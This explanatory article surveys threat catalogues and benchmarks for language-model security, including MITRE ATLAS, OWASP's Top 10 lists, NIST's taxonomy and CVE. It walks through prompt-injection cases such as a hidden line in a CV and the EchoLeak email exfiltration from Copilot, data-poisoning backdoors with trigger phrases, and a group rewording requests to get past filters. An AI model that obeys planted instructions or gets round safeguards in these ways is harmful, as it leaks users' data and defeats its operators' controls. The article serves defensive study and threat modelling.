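# Threat Catalogues and Adversarial Benchmarks for Language Models: How They Are Kept Current and What They Show About Defences

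## Attacks on language models and the public records kept of them

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece, or token, at a time, based on the text before it. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Attackers write inputs that get round the refusals or exploit the models' tendency to follow instructions. Security researchers, companies and public bodies record these attacks in threat catalogues, which are public, structured lists of attack techniques, weaknesses, vulnerabilities or incidents. They also build adversarial benchmarks, which are fixed procedures for attacking a model or a defence and scoring the result. Catalogues and benchmarks both go out of date because people keep finding new attacks and developers keep changing the models. A defence that scores well against known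 attacks may therefore fail against new ones.

### How people attack language models

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by whether they control the queries sent to the model, the documents it reads, the data it learns from, or the model itself.

Someone who can only type queries can attempt a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developer meant it to refuse. A direct prompt injection is user text that overrides the system prompt, the standing instructions that most applications give the model before the user's input. Indirect prompt injection requires control of a document the model will read. A third party plants an instruction in a web page, an email or a file, and the model reads it while working for a user, who is often the victim.

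David C gives a harmless example of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system sends a language model an instruction to score a CV against the requirements of a job, followed by the CV's text. One candidate has added a line of hidden text telling the system to skip the scoring and approve the candidate for interview. A human reader would miss the line or dismiss it. The model receives the instruction and the CV as one run of text, so it may act on the candidate's line as if the recruiter had written it.

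Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a flaw web developers encountered decades ago, in which text that a visitor enters in a form runs as a command to the database. They fixed it with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database as data that can never run as a command. NIST also compares the two flaws, but David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

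Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker slips documents into the data used to train the model. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that tied a trigger phrase to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team chose gibberish, a mild harm, because they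 could measure it during training. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger.

These attacks matter more for agents, language models that can use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code runner to carry out tasks. An agent works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. Each result can contain text written by a third party. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that jailbreaking an agent gives the attacker access to its tools for the rest of the session, as well as forbidden answers. Research has shifted towards attacks that arrive through third-party text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The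 Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and classed 20 of them as indirect. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that in July 2026 the security firm Zscaler found websites where criminals had hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The literature uses these terms less consistently than this section does. NIST treats a jailbreak as one type of direct attack, but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques that an indirect injection can use. Anyone comparing two catalogues first has to check how each one defines "prompt injection".

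### Training, filters and limits

A developer can train the model to resist attacks, put a filter on its inputs or outputs, or limit what the whole system may do. Wang and colleagues sort 41 papers on defences against prompt injection in roughly this way: 18 work on the text going in or out, 7 on the model and 16 on the agent's actions. (The fit is loose. Seven of the text papers reword or mark up the prompt and filter nothing, and three of the model papers describe detectors that read the model's internal state.)

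Training a model to resist attacks means showing it examples of attacks with the right responses, or teaching it to rank its operator's instructions above anything it finds in a document. This should make attacks that resemble the examples less successful. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, records that prompt injection succeeded less often as training methods improved, though skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. NIST gives two reasons not to expect training to close every gap. Some jailbreaks set the model's tendency to follow instructions against its tendency to refuse. Others use inputs that the model can interpret but that its safety training never covered, such as requests in a rare language. NIST also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of a behaviour, some prompt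 triggers it. The result does not establish how hard that prompt is to find, which is most of what a defender cares about in practice.

Filters are detectors that classify inputs or outputs as malicious or harmless. An operator can add one without changing the model. It will catch much of what resembles known attacks, but it will also block some harmless material. NIST warns that attackers can target the detector as well, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Such shared failures are not surprising when the detector is itself a language model.

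Limits are fixed rules in ordinary software. David C passes on a simple version: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. In the recruiting example, the part of the system that reads CVs could write a score into one field and do nothing else. The hidden line might still raise the candidate's score, but it could not send the other candidates' details to anyone, however the candidate worded it. Of the three kinds of defence, only limits can work without recognising the attack, so only they offer much protection against attacks nobody has seen yet. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, gives similar advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary,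 and to constrain what the model can do and what its outputs can reach.

Limits, however, do little about a jailbroken chatbot, where the harm lies in the answer and there is no further action to block, and they do not prevent misuse of an action that the rules allow. They can also get in the way of legitimate work. For example, an agent whose job is to follow the steps in a configuration file cannot do it if nothing in a file may influence its plan. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks and tested eight defences of various kinds on it. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Defences that acted on the agent's actions could cost up to three times as much to run as the unprotected agent, and some kept the agent safe by refusing early, which left it useless for complex tasks. None of the 41 papers in their review presents a defence against attacks that merely trap an agent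 in endless work.

Developers therefore combine the three, which is usually called defence in depth. This helps most when the layers fail on different inputs.

### One attack and a class of attacks

Suppose the recruiter's firm starts rejecting every CV that contains the exact sentence the candidate used. The next applicant rewords the sentence and gets through, because the model can take any text in a document for an instruction. An attack class is a group of attacks that work in the same way, and this one has as many members as there are ways to phrase a request. David C warns against lists of known bad phrases for this reason.

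Jailbreaks behave similarly. If a developer learns that requests in some rare language avoid refusal, it can add refusals in that language to the training data. But this class of attack includes every input that the model can understand and its safety training left out, so other languages and odd formats remain. The new training may carry over to them, but the developer can't tell without testing on cases deliberately left out of the training.

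Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 produce the attack text by automated search, yet defences and benchmarks mostly still use hand-written templates. The reviewers speak of a "false sense of security". Recent attacks on AI agents support this concern. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days, and traces all four attacks to the same flaw. If that diagnosis is right, a patch for any one attack would have left the other three working.

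Cataloguers partly choose where a class of attack begins and ends. Wang and colleagues group attacks by how the attacker produced the text, while *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* groups them by the layer of the system they hit. NIST lists some classes more than once because one technique can serve several goals. So the claim that a defence "stops" a class means little unless the reader knows which catalogue defined the class and what it includes.

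### What catalogues and benchmarks are for

A threat catalogue gives people shared names for attacks and a list of things to consider. NIST gives each type of attack an identifier, so a tester at one company and a developer at another can be sure they are discussing the same one. OWASP's list is meant to help developers and security staff decide what to work on. Neither catalogue shows whether a particular product would withstand any of the attacks listed.

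An adversarial benchmark consists of a set of test goals (things the attacker wants to happen), attacks or a procedure for producing them, and a judge, which is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The resulting score can be used to compare systems if they were tested with the same method. NIST complains that published results routinely cannot be compared because they use different assumptions and methods.

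Three rates come up often. Here are invented counts for the recruiting system, which now has a detector that checks each CV before the model reads it. Each malicious CV carries one test goal.

| Outcome | Malicious CVs | Harmless CVs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total in the test | 200 | 1,000 |
| Detector flags the CV | 180 | 30 |
| Detector lets the CV through | 20 | 970 |
| Model then obeys the hidden instruction | 12 | none to obey |

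The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%. The attack success rate is the share of test goals on which the judge finds that an attack succeeded, here 12 of 200, or 6%. It measures the whole system rather than the detector alone, and it is lower than the false negative rate because the model ignored 8 of the 20 hidden instructions that reached it.

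Even with a false positive rate of 3%, most of the detector's alarms will be false if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the firm receives 100,000 CVs and only 100 are malicious. At the same rates, the detector catches 90 attacks and flags 2,997 innocent applicants, so about 97% of its alarms are false. Lowering its threshold would catch more attacks but also turn away more innocent people. Developers face this choice with real products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because of Fable 5.1's greater skill at hacking, so its classifiers still block some harmless or borderline uses.

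An attack success rate is only as reliable as the method used to judge which attacks succeeded. Judging was easy in one experiment by Souly and colleagues, where the backdoor switched the model's output from English to German, so they measured the share of outputs containing the trigger that changed language. Whether an answer is "harmful" is much harder to judge, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

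### From a report to an updated defence

A newly found attack can pass through four stages: a report, a catalogue entry, a test case and an updated defence. The hidden line in the CV might pass through them as follows.

A researcher, a recruiter puzzled by a weak candidate's high score, or the operator's staff reading the logs may notice the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures leave traces. Whoever notices the attack reports it to the developer or to the public. The maintainers of a catalogue then decide whether the report describes a new technique or another instance of one they already list, and they write an entry in general terms. A benchmark's maintainers turn the entry into a test with a job description, CVs with and without planted instructions, and a rule for deciding whether the planted instruction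 took effect. Finally, the developer retrains the model, adjusts the filter or tightens a limit, and runs the test again.

A catalogue entry covers a whole class of attacks, but a test samples only a few of them, and the developer may fix only those few. NIST observes that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly fail against kinds of attack that their designers did not foresee. It recommends that people who propose a defence also try to break it.

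Some attacks go straight from report to defence, and the public may never see a catalogue entry or a test for them. Outsiders can reach closed models only through the company's own service, and Rando and colleagues note that companies may patch these models as new attacks come out, often without announcing the change. An older benchmark score for such a model may therefore apply to a system that no longer exists.

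## Which threat catalogues exist and what each one records

The public catalogues differ most in what they count as one entry, which may be a technique, a broad risk, a flaw in one company's product, or an event that harmed someone. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how much a catalogue covers. The ten risks on an OWASP list cover many of the same threats as the hundred or so techniques in MITRE's catalogue, and a single technique can appear as a separate flaw in many products.

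### Techniques, ranked risks and attack types

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against systems containing AI. It covers language models and agents as well as older targets such as malware detectors and face recognition. The data file that MITRE (2026) released in July lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. Prompt injection is one technique with three sub-techniques: direct, indirect and "triggered", where the planted instruction takes effect only when a later event activates it. A technique can serve several tactics. Jailbreaking, for instance, is listed under both evading defences and gaining higher privileges.

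Each technique in ATLAS has an identifier, a name, a description, creation and revision dates, the kinds of AI system it applies to, and a maturity rating, which reflects how strong the evidence is that the technique works. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the lowest rating, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in research. The next is "demonstrated", and the highest is "realized", for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. ATLAS also lists mitigations, each linked to the techniques it should hinder, and case studies, each of which describes one attack and links every step to a technique. Going by their numbering, there are 37 mitigations and 68 case studies.

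ATLAS is a better guide to what attackers could do than to what they usually do. Each case study is labelled an "incident" or an "exercise", and an exercise is an attack that researchers carried out themselves. Of the 26 newest case studies, which MITRE added between December 2025 and July 2026, 19 are exercises. Even some of the incidents did no known damage. For example, one concerns malware containing a prompt injection that failed on every model the researchers tried.

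MITRE publishes all of ATLAS as a single structured text file that software can read, and Ecosyste.ms' *ATLAS tactics, techniques, and case studies data* reproduces MITRE's instructions for loading the file into a program and checking its format. MITRE also offers the data in STIX, a standard format that security tools use to exchange information about threats. Anyone who has a language model process the file should treat it as untrusted input, because several case studies quote the attacker's text in full.

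OWASP maintains two much shorter lists, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. OWASP (2026) published the current list for language-model applications on 3 August. Its ten risks, in the order SC Media gives them, are:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs)
4. supply chain risks, such as a tampered model from a third party
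5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption, in which use of the model runs up uncontrolled costs
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure, such as a leaked system prompt
9. vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the databases an application searches for relevant text
10. improper output handling, in which other software trusts what the model produced

Each entry has an explanation, attack scenarios and mitigations. The ranking draws on expert opinion and evidence from real incidents. The ten entries differ in kind. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design fault, and misinformation can do harm with no attacker involved. This matters little to a developer deciding what to work on, but it makes the list awkward for classifying attacks, since one attack can involve several of the risks.

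OWASP first published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It covers dangers that come with autonomy, such as attackers redirecting an agent's goal or misusing its tools, and errors spreading from one agent to the next. Both lists are documents written for people to read.

NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2) is the most formal of these catalogues. It defines terms and classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security firm Vectra AI, reduces the scheme to four categories: evasion (inputs that make a model misjudge them), poisoning, privacy attacks and abuse. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, has no case histories like those in ATLAS and does not rank attacks by urgency.

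### Flaws in products and models

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the numbering system for flaws in particular products, and it holds hundreds of thousands of records. The CVE Program authorises organisations, many of them software companies, to write the records, so companies often document flaws in their own products. Each record has a number, the product and its affected versions, a short description, links, and usually a severity score and a weakness type. The weakness type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of more than 900 kinds of mistake that lead to flaws. Everyday security work depends on software being able to read both catalogues. For example, a scanner compares the software versions installed on a company's computers with those in CVE records and reports which ones need a patch.

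The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a non-profit called the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, records failures in AI systems. An entry can concern a model, a dataset or a finished product, and it can describe a failure unrelated to security, such as bias. AVID publishes its entries as structured data.

Security companies run their own databases. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language-model applications, has one that summarises research papers in short entries, each with a description, affected systems and suggested mitigations. Such a database can include attacks that no official body has given an identifier, but its quality depends on the company, which usually sells a remedy for the attacks it lists.

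### Incidents and harms

The AI Incident Database, maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, records events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Each entry names the system's alleged developer and deployer and the people harmed, and links to news reports. The database has well over 1,000 incidents, and anyone can download it. The OECD's AI incidents monitor collects events automatically from news coverage, which gives it a wide reach but leaves out events that no journalist covered.

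The MIT AI Risk Repository is a spreadsheet of risks described in earlier papers and frameworks, sorted by cause and by subject. It had 777 risks from 43 documents when it launched in August 2024, and it has grown since. It is useful for checking whether a list of risks has gaps, but it does not record events, so an entry is evidence only that someone thought the risk worth writing down.

Attacks make up a small part of what these three catalogues cover. A chatbot's bad medical advice or a biased hiring program belongs in them whether or not anyone attacked the system.

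The catalogues that security staff use most compare as follows. The table includes ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general.

| Catalogue | Maintainer | One entry is | Size | Version | Readable by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE | a technique against AI systems | 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques | July 2026 (monthly releases) | Yes |
| ATT&CK, enterprise part | MITRE | a technique against computer systems | 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques | Version 20, October 2026 | Yes |
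| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | a ranked risk | 10 | August 2026 | No, a document |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | a ranked risk | 10 | December 2025 | No, a document |
| AI 100-2 | NIST | a type of attack | One report | March 2025 | No, a document with identifiers |
| CVE | CVE Program | a flaw in a product | Hundreds of thousands | Continuous | Yes |
| CWE | MITRE | a type of weakness | More than 900 | Periodic releases | Yes |

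### How ATLAS relates to ATT&CK, and how the lists map to one another

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK but keeps the two separate. Roughly, ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, while ATT&CK covers attackers' use of AI. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page so that a company's AI agent will make a payment, the technique belongs in ATLAS. If the criminal asks a chatbot to write a convincing email to the company's accountant, it belongs in ATT&CK, because the target is a person rather than an AI system.

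Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that MITRE created a catalogue for attacks on AI because traditional security models do not fully capture the routes of attack that AI opens up. For example, poisoning a model's training data has no close counterpart in an attack on a mail server. Attacks that use AI fit more easily into MITRE's existing catalogue, ATT&CK, which is arranged by attackers' aims. According to Hermes Codex, an outside analysis of the previous ATT&CK version, MITRE's view is that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack but not the attacker's aims. ATT&CK can therefore cover these attacks with a few new techniques, and version 19 added one for querying public AI services and one for generating content. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists further "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in version 20, along with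 a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems.

The two catalogues also differ in the evidence they require. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", while ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in research. Merging them would mean either lowering ATT&CK's standard of evidence or dropping from ATLAS many attacks that defenders want to know about before attackers use them.

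However, ATLAS also includes cases in which AI was the attacker's tool and the victim was an ordinary computer. One case study covers LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to generate commands to run on computers it has infected. Ukrainian authorities attributed it to a Russian state-backed group. Another covers malware that used an OpenAI service as a hidden channel for receiving commands. Anyone studying how attackers use AI therefore has to search both catalogues.

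Of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 link to the corresponding tactic in ATT&CK. The exceptions are getting access to an AI model and preparing an attack tailored to one. Many individual techniques are linked too, so security teams that already use ATT&CK can see which parts of ATLAS are new to them.

OWASP maps its ten risks to other catalogues. SC Media counts nine, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, and OWASP's own page adds NIST, CWE and the list for agents. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance to security, risk and compliance frameworks. Such mappings show little more than that two entries overlap. Excessive agency is a design fault, whereas ATLAS lists things attackers do, so an entry in one can match the other only where a technique exploits the fault, such as making an agent call its tools. Mappings also go out of date. Anthropic matched the activity of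 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking to ATT&CK and found that they had used AI in all 14 of its tactics, but the enterprise part of ATT&CK version 20 has 15.

### EchoLeak in the catalogues

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by searching a user's email and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim found that an outsider could send someone an email with instructions hidden in ordinary-looking business text. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, it might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker. The recipient did not have to open the email or click anything. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *11th June 2025*). Microsoft had fixed it by the time it became public that June.

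The CVE record for CVE-2025-32711 says in one sentence that an AI command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It doesn't mention the email or the defences that failed. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page in a European vulnerability database, reproduces the record along with assessments from several bodies. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, scored it at 7.5 (high). The scores differ because Microsoft judged that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, and the National Vulnerability Database judged that it could do neither. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total.

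The ATLAS case study breaks the attack into 12 steps, from writing the email to the harm a company might suffer, and links each one to a technique. It shows that the attack got past a prompt-injection detector, a link filter and a restriction on where the application could load content from, which makes it far more useful than the CVE sentence for designing a test. It has no severity score, and it records that Microsoft fixed the flaw but not how. MITRE added the case study on 30 June 2026, more than a year after the disclosure.

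MITRE filed the injection itself under "triggered", because the instruction took effect only when the user later used Copilot. Most other writers would call it indirect, and Promptfoo's *EchoLeak Zero-Click Data Exfiltration* does. A search for attacks that ATLAS links to its "indirect" sub-technique would therefore miss one of the best-known indirect prompt injections.

Promptfoo's entry draws on Reddy and Gujral's case study in *EchoLeak* and has its own database number alongside the CVE number. Promptfoo adds five groups of mitigations, such as limiting which data the assistant may combine, and lists the affected systems as those that predate a May 2025 fix. It gives no severity and warns that nobody has documented an independent reproduction of the attack. Another company, Aviatrix, marks the flaw as "exploited in the wild", although CISA recorded no exploitation in June 2025 and MITRE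 reported no evidence of any a year later. The official sources are more believable here, which shows why a single vendor's database is not enough to establish whether a flaw has been exploited.

The remaining catalogues record less about EchoLeak. Each OWASP entry covers a whole risk, and EchoLeak falls under at least two of them, prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. NIST's category of indirect prompt injection covers it, but the 2025 edition came out before EchoLeak was disclosed. A catalogue of harms would have almost nothing to record, since nobody is known to have lost any data.

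None of the CVE, ATLAS and Promptfoo entries for EchoLeak identifies the language model behind Copilot, so an outsider cannot tell which other products might share the weakness. The entries also omit the attack's success rate. A benchmark's maintainers would need to know or measure that rate before turning EchoLeak into a test.

### Whether a model's behaviour belongs in CVE

CVE is designed for flaws that sit in certain versions of a product and that customers get rid of by installing a later one. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers never choose a version and have nothing to install. The EchoLeak record has a dash in the field for the affected version and a tag marking the product as an exclusively hosted service. Its version data doesn't distinguish the vulnerable Copilot of early 2025 from the repaired one. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows the same dash in Microsoft's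 record for a later flaw in the Word version of Copilot.

Tools built on CVE can then produce odd results. For example, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%, higher than for 94% of all CVE records. But nobody could exploit EchoLeak by then, because Microsoft had fixed it some 18 months earlier on the only servers that had it. An analyst who sorted flaws by this score would put EchoLeak ahead of thousands that still need attention.

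The weakness types fit badly too. In August 2025 the record classed EchoLeak as CWE-77, command injection, according to the copy in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. It now lists CWE-74, a broader type that covers injection in general. The CWE text in stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in its input, and so confuses data with control. That description suits SQL injection, but in a prompt any ordinary sentence may work as an instruction, so there are no special elements to neutralise. Since late 2024 CWE has had a better match in CWE-1427, which concerns untrusted input in the prompts of language models. Microsoft's record does not use it, so a count of prompt injections by weakness type would leave out EchoLeak.

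It is also difficult to count flaws in language models. Willison observed that the same pattern of attack had already appeared in a dozen products. CVE gives each of these flaws its own number, but it has no number for the property that makes them all possible, which is that a model cannot tell instructions from data. With jailbreaks it is hard even to say what one flaw would be. ATLAS has a case study of Storm-2139, a group that sold access to Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models with the safeguards bypassed. When a filter blocked a request, the group's members changed the wording and tried again. If every wording that worked got its own CVE number, the list would never stop growing, but a single number for the whole class could never be closed. It is also unclear when to call such a flaw fixed. A bug in ordinary code is usually present or absent, but a model might obey a hidden instruction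 in 20% of attempts before a round of training and 1% afterwards, and someone would have to decide whether 1% counts as fixed.

There is still a good case for using CVE. The ATLAS case study, Promptfoo's entry, the paper by Reddy and Gujral and INCIBE's page all cite CVE-2025-32711, so a reader or a program can tell that they describe the same flaw. CVE also leaves a public record. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, where no customer would have noticed, but a customer who wants to know whether confidential email was at risk in early 2025 can now refer to the vendor's admission. Finally, CVE already has a working system of scores, alerts and national databases, which a separate catalogue for AI would have to build from nothing.

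Many flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws with versions and patches. In July 2025 someone slipped malicious code into version 1.84.0 of an extension for Amazon's coding assistant. The code contained an error and never ran successfully, and Amazon removed it in 1.85.0. This flaw is recorded as CVE-2025-8217, and the CVE system handles it well. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, executed part of the model's output as a program, so one prompt injection could run code on the host machine. Microsoft could fix this flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in the toolkit without changing how any model behaves.

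The disagreement is about which part of the system people count as flawed. Prompt injection usually does serious damage only when a model follows an injected instruction and the software around it then allows a harmful action. The software problem is a product flaw that a company can repair and CVE can describe, but following injected instructions is closer to a permanent property of present models. In EchoLeak, Copilot followed the instructions in an email, and the surrounding protections let the data out. CVE is a reasonable place to record that such a hole existed and that the company closed it, but the record doesn't prove that Copilot has stopped following hidden instructions.

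This distinction is not always clear in practice. Microsoft researchers found that a coding agent from Anthropic, running automatically on a software project, could leak a secret key if an outsider planted instructions in a comment. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in version 2.1.128. CVE was built to record flaws like this one, with a known version and a patch, yet the ATLAS case study cites no CVE number for it.

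### Choosing a catalogue for the job

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. ATLAS suits it best, because its techniques cover an attack from preparation to harm and its case studies show how attackers combine them. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS for this purpose, having found that teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. The maturity ratings can help a team avoid spending as much time on an attack that has worked once in a laboratory as on one that criminals use. NIST's report helps when two groups need to agree on what a word means.

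CVE remains the main catalogue to watch for patching, since scanners and suppliers use it. It works well for agent toolkits, extensions and other software a company installs. For a hosted assistant, a CVE record mostly documents a past flaw, and an operator can do more by limiting what the assistant may read and where it may send data.

A team with a small budget and no security specialist can start with OWASP's lists to set its priorities. But the rankings reflect the average application. A company whose chatbot has no tools and no access to private data may care more about misinformation, ranked seventh, than about excessive agency, ranked third.

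People who study harm need the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, and can use the MIT repository to look for kinds of harm they have not considered. Incident counts from the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor reflect press coverage as much as the frequency of events, so a yearly rise may mean only that journalists became more interested. Both sources also give poor coverage of the attacks that matter most to a defender, because a flaw that researchers found and a company fixed before it caused harm may never reach the news.

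## How threat catalogues are updated and how their entries are ranked

MITRE and OWASP both rely on outsiders to report new attacks. MITRE adds entries to ATLAS one by one and grades the evidence for each, while OWASP replaces its whole list every year or two and ranks the ten entries. For the 2026 list, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with incident records for the first time, and the two differed sharply on prompt injection, the top-ranked risk.

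### How an attack gets into ATLAS

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study, and Cunningham and Dotter describe new procedures meant to make submitting them easier. Much of the material comes from companies that work with MITRE through the Secure AI project, which began in 2024. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks, contributed to the phase that ended in April 2026. That phase produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

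Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, has been one of the more active contributors. It worked with MITRE on the September 2025 release and the first release of 2026, for which it lists five techniques and a case study. The case study covers SesameOp, the malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service. Zenity says SesameOp inspired one of the five techniques, so a single documented attack led to a general entry. The origin of another technique, "AI Agent Clickbait", is less clear. It covers web pages designed to lure an agent into a harmful click, and Zenity illustrates it with a hypothetical company.

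Zenity also says that buyers increasingly ask whether a security product maps its alerts to ATLAS. A company that helps write the techniques therefore has a commercial interest in which ones appear. This doesn't make the entries wrong, and Zenity's researchers may well see attacks on agents before MITRE does. But attacks that a vendor sells protection against may reach ATLAS sooner than equally serious attacks that no product addresses.

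Someone then has to check the submission. MITRE publishes schemas (formal descriptions of the fields an entry must have) alongside the data, as its *ATLAS Data* explains, so a program can reject an entry with a missing field. A person has to judge whether the attack ever worked, and the public notes contain little about how that person decides. For example, the September 2025 release note credits a user with a new case study but doesn't describe how anyone verified it. A reader who plans to rely on a case study should check its references.

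The same release introduced the maturity rating, which runs from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized". MITRE rates a technique "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, or in a demonstration on a realistic system.

The hidden line in the CV would count as feasible once a researcher had shown it working on a test model, demonstrated once testers had tried it on a realistic recruiting system, and realized once a candidate had used it on an employer.

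A grade reflects the best evidence so far, not how common an attack is, so a technique that one gang used once gets the same grade as one that criminals use every day. The definitions also give MITRE no reason to lower a grade, since it remains true that attackers "have used" a technique long after developers have blocked it. A low grade can mean that attackers have never tried a technique or that nobody has caught them, so it is a poor reason to ignore an attack. Grades are still useful for deciding which of a hundred techniques to read about first, and visitors to the ATLAS website can now filter by them.

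Finally, MITRE publishes the entry. Its website lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, or roughly one every three months, with a seven-month gap in 2024. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, which shorten the wait for a finished entry but not the time before someone writes it. It was already releasing monthly when it added EchoLeak in June 2026, a year after the flaw became public.

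### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE can move much faster when an event seems important enough. On 9 February 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced a report on security incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that makes decisions and completes tasks without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched each incident's events to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed the order of the steps. They then looked for "chokepoint" techniques, the ones attackers relied on, where a defence might interrupt several attacks at once.

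*MITRE ATLAS*, a page of notes on the site AI Era, says the investigation identified seven new techniques and links the investigation to a flaw numbered CVE-2026-25253. A CVE number normally begins with the year someone reserved it or made the flaw public, so MITRE probably finished its report less than six weeks after the flaw entered the CVE system.

Cunningham and Dotter mention the first ATLAS "Rapid Response Report" and describe a process for investigating major events quickly. The OpenClaw work fits that description. However, a fast investigation covers only the incidents that surface in the first weeks, and those may come from the researchers who were quickest to publish. A chokepoint in that sample may not be one in later attacks, particularly if attackers read the report.

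### Versions, corrections and retired entries

A catalogue that changes every month is hard to cite. MITRE gives each release of the ATLAS data a version number, but the website is numbered separately. In September 2025 the website was at version 4.6.0 and the data at 5.0.0. Anyone who maps a product or a test to ATLAS should record the data version.

Entries are also renamed. The September 2025 release changed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" because people had come to speak more of agents and tools than of plugins. A team searching its old reports for this entry therefore has to use the old name.

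MITRE has a more developed process for updating its older catalogue, ATT&CK. It publishes human-readable and machine-readable changelogs, and it issues smaller corrections between the main versions. Some changes still make work for users. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". A security team that had labelled years of alerts with the old tactic had to decide which new one applied to each alert.

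Maintainers can deprecate an entry, which marks it as retired without deleting it. Existing references to it still work, and the maintainers can restore it later. In October 2026 MITRE restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11 of ATT&CK, nine versions earlier.

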